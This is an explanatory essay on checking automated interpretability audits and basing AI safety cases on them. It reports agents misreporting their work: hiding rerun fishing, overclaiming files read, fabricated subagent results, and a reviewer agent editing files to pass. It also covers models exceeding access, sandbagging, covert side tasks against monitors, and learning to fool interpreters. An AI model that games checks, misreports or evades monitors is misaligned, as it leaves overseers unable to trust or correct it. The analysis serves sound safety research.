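The simplest safeguard is to let the agent search freely on one set of prompts, then test its chosen explanation once on an unseen set. If the agent tests several explanations on the unseen set, the auditor can divide the permitted error rate by the number of explanations. With 20 explanations and a 5% limit, each would have to pass a test that a wrong explanation passes only 0.25% of the time. Anani and colleagues use both precautions. They propose and confirm each decision on separate random samples, and they set a stricter threshold to account for the number of components.

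This correction requires a complete record of what the agent tried, so the system that runs the experiments should keep the log, not the agent. When the record is missing or incomplete, an auditor can have other agents repeat the analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* proposes using many agents to sample and log the plausible ways of analysing the data, so that a reader can see how unusual the reported result is. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues for experiments that try to refute a claim, because an agent can easily keep running analyses until some pattern looks stable. If an audit found nothing, the auditor would then ask a second agent to find a harmful mechanism that the first one missed.

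## Which parts of the work should stay with people?

When one agent challenges another's conclusion, a person still has to read both reports. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, argues that general-purpose agents could already run interpretability experiments by 2025, and that the bottleneck has moved to reviewing and trusting those experiments. Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and causal tests can check many of the findings.

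Handing a task to an agent therefore saves a person's time only if the result is cheap to check. Suppose a task takes a person D hours and checking an agent's version takes V hours. If a share p of the agent's results fail the check, and the person then has to do the task anyway, the expected time is V + pD. This is less than D when

V < (1 − p)D

If an agent fails at a 20-hour task half the time, the check has to take less than 10 hours. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure, but a quick read may miss some.

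Research tasks often don't meet this condition. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that verifying a statistical analysis takes the same knowledge as choosing one. The checker also has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning, which a person who did the work would already know.

### Task by task

| Task | How a person could check an agent's result | Is checking cheaper than doing? |
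|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Think about what else the audit should ask | No |
| Form hypotheses | Test them | Yes, for the hypotheses proposed |
| Design experiments | Look for rival explanations that predict the same result | Sometimes |
| Run experiments | Rerun them and compare the numbers | Yes |
| Check the code | Run it on cases with known answers and read the key parts | Usually |
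| Judge the evidence | Weigh it again | No |
| Decide | Weigh the risks again | No |

Missing a hypothesis is more serious than proposing a bad one, which an experiment can refute, so people should write down their own hypotheses before they read the agent's. They can check an experiment's design quickly only if they already know the rival explanations.

Code is usually easier to check than a proof in ordinary language, according to *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, but subtle bugs can still invalidate a conclusion. An agent's judgment of the evidence, or its decision about what to do, is harder to check because a person can only do so properly by reaching their own verdict.

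### How agents do as researchers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found a similar divide between what agents do well and what they do badly. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their early hypotheses resembled those of the papers' authors. But those authors graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

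The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One tried a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The expert reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". An auditing agent that reasoned the same way would declare a model free of hidden goals after a few failed searches.

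AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work, but they listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewing system never accepted a draft, but this doesn't show that it can recognise good work, since a system that rejected everything would have the same record. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them.

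Engineering isn't always safe to delegate either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, which show that agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

#### Reports that hide the failure

A reviewer could cope with frequent failures if the agents' reports disclosed them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which the reports did not disclose them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had developed and the agents had never seen. The better result achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

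Both models repeated almost identical training runs to get a higher score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. The write-ups contained no outright falsehoods, but they described the methods in detail and omitted that those methods did little or drew on earlier work. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

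The agents with the two unpublished papers were more candid. Their subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five. Reviewers can't tell in advance how candid a report is.

Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. The agent left some files unopened in two-thirds of the runs, and in about four out of five of those runs it didn't tell the user. In runs with misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

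*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes a security audit in which Fable 5 wrote that it had read "the full service source", but it had opened only 41 of the 100 files. It found none of the four planted defects, although one was in a file it had opened.

An agent could just as easily report that it had examined every feature related to deception. A tamper-proof log of its tool calls would show whether it had, with almost no extra work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, concludes more generally that reviewers have to verify the research process, because a polished paper can hide failures that are visible only in the code and logs.

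Reading a raw log is hard, though. In three user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checking an agent's steps had trouble with its built-in assumptions, and their own standards for a correct answer shifted. A simple program should therefore extract the basic facts, such as how many runs the agent made and which features it never looked at, before a person reads the conclusions.

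### An AI reviewer that reruns the experiments

MechEvalAgent, which Tan helped to develop, automates more of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system needs a study's plan, code, data and report, and that separate agents fill in yes-or-no checklists on coherence, reproducibility and generalisability.

A study is coherent if its code follows the plan and its results support the conclusions. The agent that tests reproducibility repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so it can't copy the published numbers. Another agent compares the outcomes. Tests of generalisability use a new model, new data or a related task.

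Bai and colleagues tried this on 30 interpretability studies, 20 by agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, though some failures were as minor as a missing software package. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. Versions that could not run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time and failed too many studies, so an AI that only reads reports is a poor substitute.

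In one study, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer noticed nothing wrong. In another study, a person caught an error that MechEvalAgent missed. A figure that supposedly covered a whole multilingual task came from translation alone.

The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, or 118 in all. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both missed. If the two kinds of reviewer overlook things independently, the capture–recapture formula, which ecologists use to count animals, gives

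estimated total = 87 × 118 / 67 ≈ 153

Together, people and MechEvalAgent found 138, which leaves about 15 that both missed. The estimate of 15 would be higher if they tend to miss the same things. It is also uncertain because some of the disagreements came from different readings of the checklist.

A human review took 2.2 hours on average, while MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes to review an agent's study. But in early trials it sometimes edited the study's files to justify a pass, even though it was instructed not to. The researchers then restricted its access to the files. They suggest that AI reviewers handle the checks that require running code, and that people judge a study's novelty, framing and scope.

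### Showing people where the explanations disagree

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system for reviewing feature labels, to make better use of people's attention. Three language models each explain a feature, and three automatic tests score each explanation. An expert sees the phrases the explanations have in common, the nine scores, and the texts that activate the feature. The expert marks some features as well explained or faulty, and a classifier extends these judgements to the rest. DECODE suggests which features to mark next, starting with typical ones and moving on to those where the classifier is unsure or other classifiers contradict it.

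Three experts used it to sort a dictionary of 16,384 features. Each took about two hours and labelled only 138 to 168 items by hand. The researchers scored the results by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. A rule based only on automatic measures scored 0.36, single experts scored 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts together scored 0.62.

The labels that experts assigned by hand were much better than the classifier's, scoring 0.60 to 0.65 compared with 0.23 to 0.29. Combining the experts helped mostly because it replaced the classifier's labels with human ones, which added a net 158 correct labels, compared with 9 from majority voting.

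The score of 0.62 covers only the 233 difficult features in the reference set, each of which at least one expert had categorised by hand. It is weak evidence about the other 16,151, which depend on the classifier.

Two of the three experts mostly disregarded the automatic scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them. One expert wanted to check a random sample of the features that the classifier was confident about. Another wanted to type in a sentence and see whether it activated the feature.

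### Experts who don't know the internals

DECODE is for interpretability researchers, who are scarce. Barez's January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system for people who know their own field but not how neural networks work.

In Barez's main example, a doctor asks a medical AI system which factors it considered when making a recommendation about surgery. An investigator model, similar to an activation oracle, reads the system's activations, and its output lists heart condition and age as the most important factors, with hair colour also playing a part. The doctor replies that hair colour should not matter, and an agent permanently changes the system's weights. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. Barez's agenda contains proposed experiments but no results.

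The main objection is that the doctor can't tell when the investigator is wrong. A doctor will notice that hair colour is a bad reason for surgery, but if the investigator leaves it out, the explanation looks sensible. Barez writes that the investigator is reliable only for the kinds of concept in its training, and a doctor is unlikely to know them.

The correction has a similar weakness. The agent adjusts the weights so that the investigator answers "No" when asked whether hair colour influences the decision, and the investigator then helps to verify the change. The system might still use hair colour but learn to produce activations that the investigator misreads. A better test is to change the hair colour in the patient's record and see whether the recommendation changes, which requires no knowledge of the internals.

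Experts can also ask for a bad correction. In another of Barez's examples, a patient is coughing and breathless after a long flight. The model diagnoses a lung infection, and Barez presents jet lag as more probable. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, so steering the model towards jet lag could harm later patients. Barez acknowledges that permanent changes can compound, and plans to monitor their side effects.

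This approach works better for medical errors than for hidden goals. Doctors can draw on medical knowledge that doesn't come from the AI system, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a deceptive model works inside.

### Three ways to spend fifty hours

An auditor with 50 hours of reviewers' time could use it to check a random sample of labels, check the labels AI systems disagree about, or redo the experiments the verdict depends on. The table assumes ten minutes per label and 2.2 hours per experiment, which is the time Bai and colleagues' reviewers needed per study. Experiments would take longer if reviewers had to write new code.

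| Arrangement | What 50 hours buys | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 300 labels | Common ones, including those that all the AI systems make | Rare ones |
| Disagreements | 300 disputed labels | Those that only some of the AI systems make | Those that they all make |
| Key experiments | About 22 experiments | Bugs, selective reporting and false causal claims | Anything the agent never examined |

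Suppose 10,000 of a million labels are wrong, and two interpreters disagree about 20,000 labels, including 6,000 of the wrong ones. Auditors who check 300 disputed labels would find about 90 errors, compared with about three in 300 random labels. Reviewing disputed labels is therefore a much better way to find errors to correct. But it would never reveal the other 4,000 errors, on which the interpreters agree, so auditors still need to check a random sample.

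Redoing experiments takes more work per item, but the number of items depends on the verdict, not on the size of the dictionary. Reviewers should choose their own prompts and write the central calculation themselves, because rerunning an agent's code would repeat any bugs in it.

How reviewers should divide their time depends on the audit's result. If the audit reports a flaw, they should spend most of their time redoing the experiment that supports the claim. If it reports no flaw, there is no such experiment to redo, so the random sample and the log of what the agent examined matter more. Reviewers can also have the agent repeat the whole audit on a copy of the model with a planted flaw, without telling it which copy it has, to see whether it finds the flaw.

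## How much can a safety case rest on automated interpretability?

After an audit, somebody has to decide whether to deploy the model. AI developers and government institutes have become interested in basing this decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Six industries in the UK already use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early and detailed proposal for applying them to AI. An interpreter's findings can be evidence in a safety case, but they support only some of the steps from "the interpreter found no harmful goal" to "the model is safe to deploy".

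### Claim, argument, evidence and scope

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The scope of the case is a particular system in a particular setting.

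In a safety case for a lift, the claim might be that the lift can safely carry ten people. The evidence is that the cable held the weight of a hundred people in a test, and the argument is that a cable that strong will hold ten despite wear and sudden stops. The scope is this lift, with this cable, until the next inspection.

Engineers build lifts to a specification and know how they fail. But Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and that its behaviour varies with the prompt. When a company builds on another firm's model, that model may also change without notice, and the old evidence may then no longer apply.

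Clymer and colleagues add a threshold to the safety case, in which the developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period is below, for example, 0.1%. The developer states what it will deploy and where, lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable, and argues that each is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case" for the opposite conclusion, and that auditors withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the safety case.

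### From a clean report to a decision

Suppose an interpreter examines a model and reports no harmful goal. Each conclusion in the table follows from the one above it only if the assumption beside it holds.

| Conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The interpreter found no sign of a harmful goal | It left nothing important out of its report |
| There was no sign in what it examined | It would have recognised one |
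| The model has no harmful goal | A harmful goal would have left signs in the prompts, layers and features examined |
| The model will have no harmful goal in use | Neither an update nor anything the model processes in use will give it one |
| The model will not cause severe harm | Only a model with a harmful goal would do so |
| The model is safe to deploy | People will use it as the safety case describes, and the remaining risk is acceptable |

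A better interpreter helps only with the top three rows. The fifth assumption is doubtful even for current models. In its April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get around technical obstacles, even when this could cause damage. Anthropic had no evidence that a hidden goal was responsible, since the behaviour was usually consistent with trying to complete the assigned task. An interpreter could therefore have correctly reported that the model had no hidden goal and still missed the main alignment problem Anthropic knew about.

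The fourth assumption can fail if something in a prompt triggers bad behaviour and one copy of the model passes that behaviour on to others, for instance through code or messages. Anthropic considers this risk low for Mythos Preview because its staff and automated monitors read those channels. But no examination before deployment could find a goal that arises afterwards.

### Where interpretability fits

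Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types, and expect developers to move down the list as AI becomes more powerful:

- **Inability:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it could not do so with the existing safeguards in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisors judge that it is safe.

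Evidence that a model has no harmful goal mainly supports a trustworthiness argument. One such argument is that the model's internal representations of whether its actions are safe show that it "believes" its actions are harmless. Clymer and colleagues thought making this argument would probably require fundamental research advances. When they rated their example arguments for practicality, strength and scalability, one of the highest-rated relied on the model's written reasoning.

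If people can check the claims that the verdict depends on, an automated interpreter's report is ordinary evidence. If they can't, they are deferring to an AI advisor and need a separate argument that its judgement is at least as reliable as a person's.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, give interpretability a smaller role. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They break down the risk as

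P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

Inability arguments address the left-hand term, while control arguments address the right-hand term, as do arguments that the model could do little harm even if it tried. Interpretability could help lower the middle term, for example by showing whether a model tries to tell staged temptations from real opportunities. But Balesni and colleagues considered the science of alignment arguments too immature for a safety case to depend on, so they used such arguments only as support.

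#### Does anyone understand the safety case?

More recent work has tried to standardise safety cases for AI. Lee and colleagues, for example, list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence that a developer can draw on. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. In an August 2026 proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true, because people work under time pressure and AI can generate coherent documents that nobody understands.

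They propose that the decision-maker write a statement, which others can challenge, about how well they understand the decision, how it was framed, the system in its setting, and the safety argument. For each of these, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters.

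In an audit, the decision-maker might have to predict what the model will do when researchers suppress a feature that the verdict depends on. Someone who had read only the interpreter's summary would probably struggle to do this.

Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to identify simplifications and ask whether they are "true enough" for the decision. Feature labels are simplifications. The label "expiry dates on food" may be good enough for browsing a dictionary of features, but not for auditing how a model handles visa applications.

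The method is at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues applied it to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and to a fictional robotics company's plan to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 5% of models like the one under review are misaligned, and that the interpreter gives a clean report to 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned, and 15 of these get a clean report. So do 855 of the 950 aligned models. The chance that a model with a clean report is misaligned is therefore

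P(misaligned | clean) = 15 / (15 + 855) ≈ 1.7%

The report has cut the risk by about two-thirds. But the 30% figure has to come from somewhere, most likely from models with planted flaws, and the interpreter may be unable to see the kind of misalignment that arises naturally. Suppose there is an even chance that it is blind in this way, in which case every misaligned model gets a clean report. The overall chance that a misaligned model gets one is then

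0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%

and the risk after a clean report is

P(misaligned | clean) = 32.5 / (32.5 + 855) ≈ 3.7%

Making the interpreter more sensitive to the flaws it can detect doesn't solve this. Even if it caught every misaligned model when it wasn't blind, a clean report would lower the risk only to 2.8%. Reducing the chance of blindness from 50% to 10%, with no other improvement, would lower the risk to 2.1%. Developers would therefore gain more from testing interpreters on unfamiliar kinds of flaw than from raising their scores on familiar ones.

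Balesni and colleagues' formula shows how effective other safeguards would still have to be. The figures below assume that the model can scheme, that a misaligned model would do so, and that the developer wants the risk of an unacceptable outcome to be below 0.1%. Without an interpreter, the safeguards would have to prevent such an outcome in 98% of cases where a model schemes. A clean report lowers this requirement to about 94%, or to about 97% if there is an even chance of blindness.

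These inputs are invented. Balesni and colleagues warn that current methods of estimating such probabilities would very likely give miscalibrated numbers, and they use the formula to organise the reasoning. An error in the assumed chance of blindness could easily affect the result more than the interpreter's measured accuracy does.

### Anthropic's April 2026 argument

Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview is one of the most detailed public arguments of this kind. It has two parts, one on whether the model would attempt something harmful and one on whether an attempt would succeed. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low, but higher than for earlier models.

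The audit found no hidden tendencies that would significantly raise the risk. Anthropic considers three explanations: the model has no such tendencies, it has them and hid them, or the audit never triggered them. Anthropic argues against the third mainly by citing monitored use by its own staff, which probably includes the kinds of opportunity a misaligned model would exploit.

It considers deliberate hiding unlikely because Mythos Preview seems bad at it. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long written reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In another test, no recent Claude model could reliably keep a password secret over a long conversation with an AI investigator trying to extract it.

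Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The tests put the secret in the prompt, which may make the secret harder to keep than a goal learned in training. Anthropic also can't rule out that the model did badly on purpose, although it considers this unlikely.

Evidence from inside the model plays a minor role. Anthropic argues that earlier models had no dangerous hidden goals, mainly on the grounds that heavy use would have revealed them, and adds that it is "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of internal investigation. It also used the experiments that suppressed representations of being tested to argue that test awareness had not spoiled the audit. Its main evidence for this was again real use, and it had not tried the suppression in its most realistic audits.

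Anthropic also expects some protection from future advances in interpretability. One of the six routes to harm it considers is that Mythos Preview might poison its successors' training data. Anthropic expects better methods for comparing models, and for tracing behaviour back to training data, to make poisoned models harder to deploy. It rates these future improvements as a weak protection. In its summary of all six routes, it rates no protection higher than moderate.

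The April argument would be slightly weaker without the internal evidence. It relies more on the claim that the model is bad at keeping secrets, which is its main reason for thinking that a clean audit is informative.

### The August 2026 argument

Anthropic's next risk report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

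The new report defines a computation inside the model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the definition, in which this person uses "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Most of the evidence, however, concerns what models do and write.

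Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds that it already knows about and kinds that it doesn't. It divides the unknown kinds into those that would appear across a broad range of inputs and those that would appear only in particular contexts. For each, the risk is

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

The argument starts from Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Such abilities would let a model undermine oversight on purpose, for example by reasoning in secret or disguising its actions. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

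| Claim | How it depends on weak covert abilities |
|---|---|
| Known misalignment does little expected harm | Anthropic has seen no sign of covert misalignment, but a model with strong covert abilities might show none |
| Severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Similarly trained earlier models showed no signs of it, and Anthropic assumes that it would have noticed them |
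| Unknown misalignment in particular contexts does little expected harm | The same reasoning applies, but with less confidence because the behaviour is rarer |
| Most harm would be prevented | A model would probably make several attempts, and monitors would probably catch at least one |

Much of the argument rests on Claim 1, and the evidence for it comes from tests in which models did badly at covert tasks. thezvi objects that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise those tests, but adds that evidence from natural language autoencoders provides some reassurance. This internal evidence therefore helps to support Claim 1. It would have to be much more reliable to support the claim on its own, since the autoencoders missed some of the suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had put in writing.

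thezvi also doubts that misalignment limited to particular contexts is much less dangerous, because the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. And Anthropic's trust in its own ability to notice problems has a recent counterexample. It discovered that Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems only in a retrospective review, which thezvi says was prompted by events at OpenAI.

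Anthropic changed the rating to "low" because it had become less certain of the argument as a whole. Taken at face value, its claims still implied that the risk from the routes it had analysed was very low. In the Bayesian example, this is like raising the probability that the interpreter is blind without learning anything new about the model.

### What outside reviewers found

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to the argument, a model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human to do so, and tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of them.

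In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each had spent about a day a week on it for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, but identifies basic gaps in its scope:

- The safety case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
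- It does not say whether the system is the language model alone or also includes its tools, memory and safeguards.
- It covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It does not say what would make it invalid, even though DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that the model is supposed to lack.

An audit based on interpretability needs to specify which system it covers, because a clean report on a language model doesn't cover the same model with a long-term memory. The developer should also say in advance what finding would overturn the verdict.

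The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both were accidents, and Knight's losses fall short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage even if nobody tries to hide it.

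DeepMind supported this premise with a short comparison to human employees, whom ordinary oversight has usually stopped from sabotaging their companies. The premise is about how organisations fail, so an interpreter could explain every feature in Gemini without exposing the premise's weakness.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR's confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence available only after release.

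Many developers have published less for outsiders to review. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found no substantive analysis of the risk of losing control in the documents from Google DeepMind for Gemini 3.1, xAI for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI reported relevant evidence, including some on monitoring. Meta did better with Muse Spark by combining its evidence into an overall assessment.

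### A second signal

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubts that interpretability, or any other current approach, can detect deception with high reliability. Nanda still thinks interpretability can be useful alongside other methods, because its errors differ from theirs.

To see why that matters, suppose in the Bayesian example that a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning also passes 90% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones. After a clean result from the monitor, the risk is 1.7%. If an interpreter with an even chance of blindness also gives a clean report, and the two err independently, the risk falls to about 1.3%. If the two always gave the same answer, the risk would stay at 1.7%.

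Anthropic's interpretability team uses its tools in roughly this way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Lindsey posted on December 3, 2026, the team wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that it would focus on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating activations into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such translations in production. The team also wrote that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

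Developers can reasonably use a monitor every day without relying on it in a safety case. A monitor is worth running if it occasionally catches a problem, but a safety case also treats the absence of alerts as evidence that the system is aligned, which requires the monitor's miss rate to be known and low.

#### The case for relying on it more

Developers can't wait for a perfect interpreter, because the other ways to check alignment are getting worse. Models increasingly recognise behavioural tests, and recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

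This threatens a central part of the April argument. Anthropic accepted that models often leave important things out of their written reasoning, but argued that a model could do only limited thinking about a topic without writing about it, because complex reasoning in many steps had to pass through the text. The more a model can work out internally, the more it could plan in secret, and the activations would be the only record of such a plan.

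Training can also make written reasoning misleading. A technical error let the software that scored Mythos Preview during training read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error may have rewarded reasoning that looked good, but Anthropic does not know whether it had a significant effect. By contrast, Anthropic says it did not train the model against monitors that read activations, so the model had less opportunity to learn to fool them.

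Suppose the reasoning monitor's miss rate doubles from 30% to 60% while the interpreter stays exactly as it was, with an even chance of blindness. The risk of misalignment after clean results would be:

| Clean results from | Reasoning monitor misses 30% | Reasoning monitor misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor alone | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Reasoning monitor and interpreter | 1.3% | 2.5% |

The interpreter now removes about 0.9 percentage points of risk instead of 0.5, so it deserves more attention and funding, but the total risk has almost doubled. A developer in this position would have good reason to rely more on interpretability, but it should claim less in its safety case and, for example, give the model less access or keep more human review.

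Relying more on the interpreter would also pressure developers to train models until it stopped reporting problems, and a model trained this way might learn to produce activations that look harmless. Anthropic tries to avoid this by treating its audits and monitors as a test set. When they reveal a fault, its researchers build a separate, simpler test to develop the fix, and train on data that differs from both that test and the audits. If a developer abandoned that separation, the interpreter's clean reports would lose much of their value as evidence.
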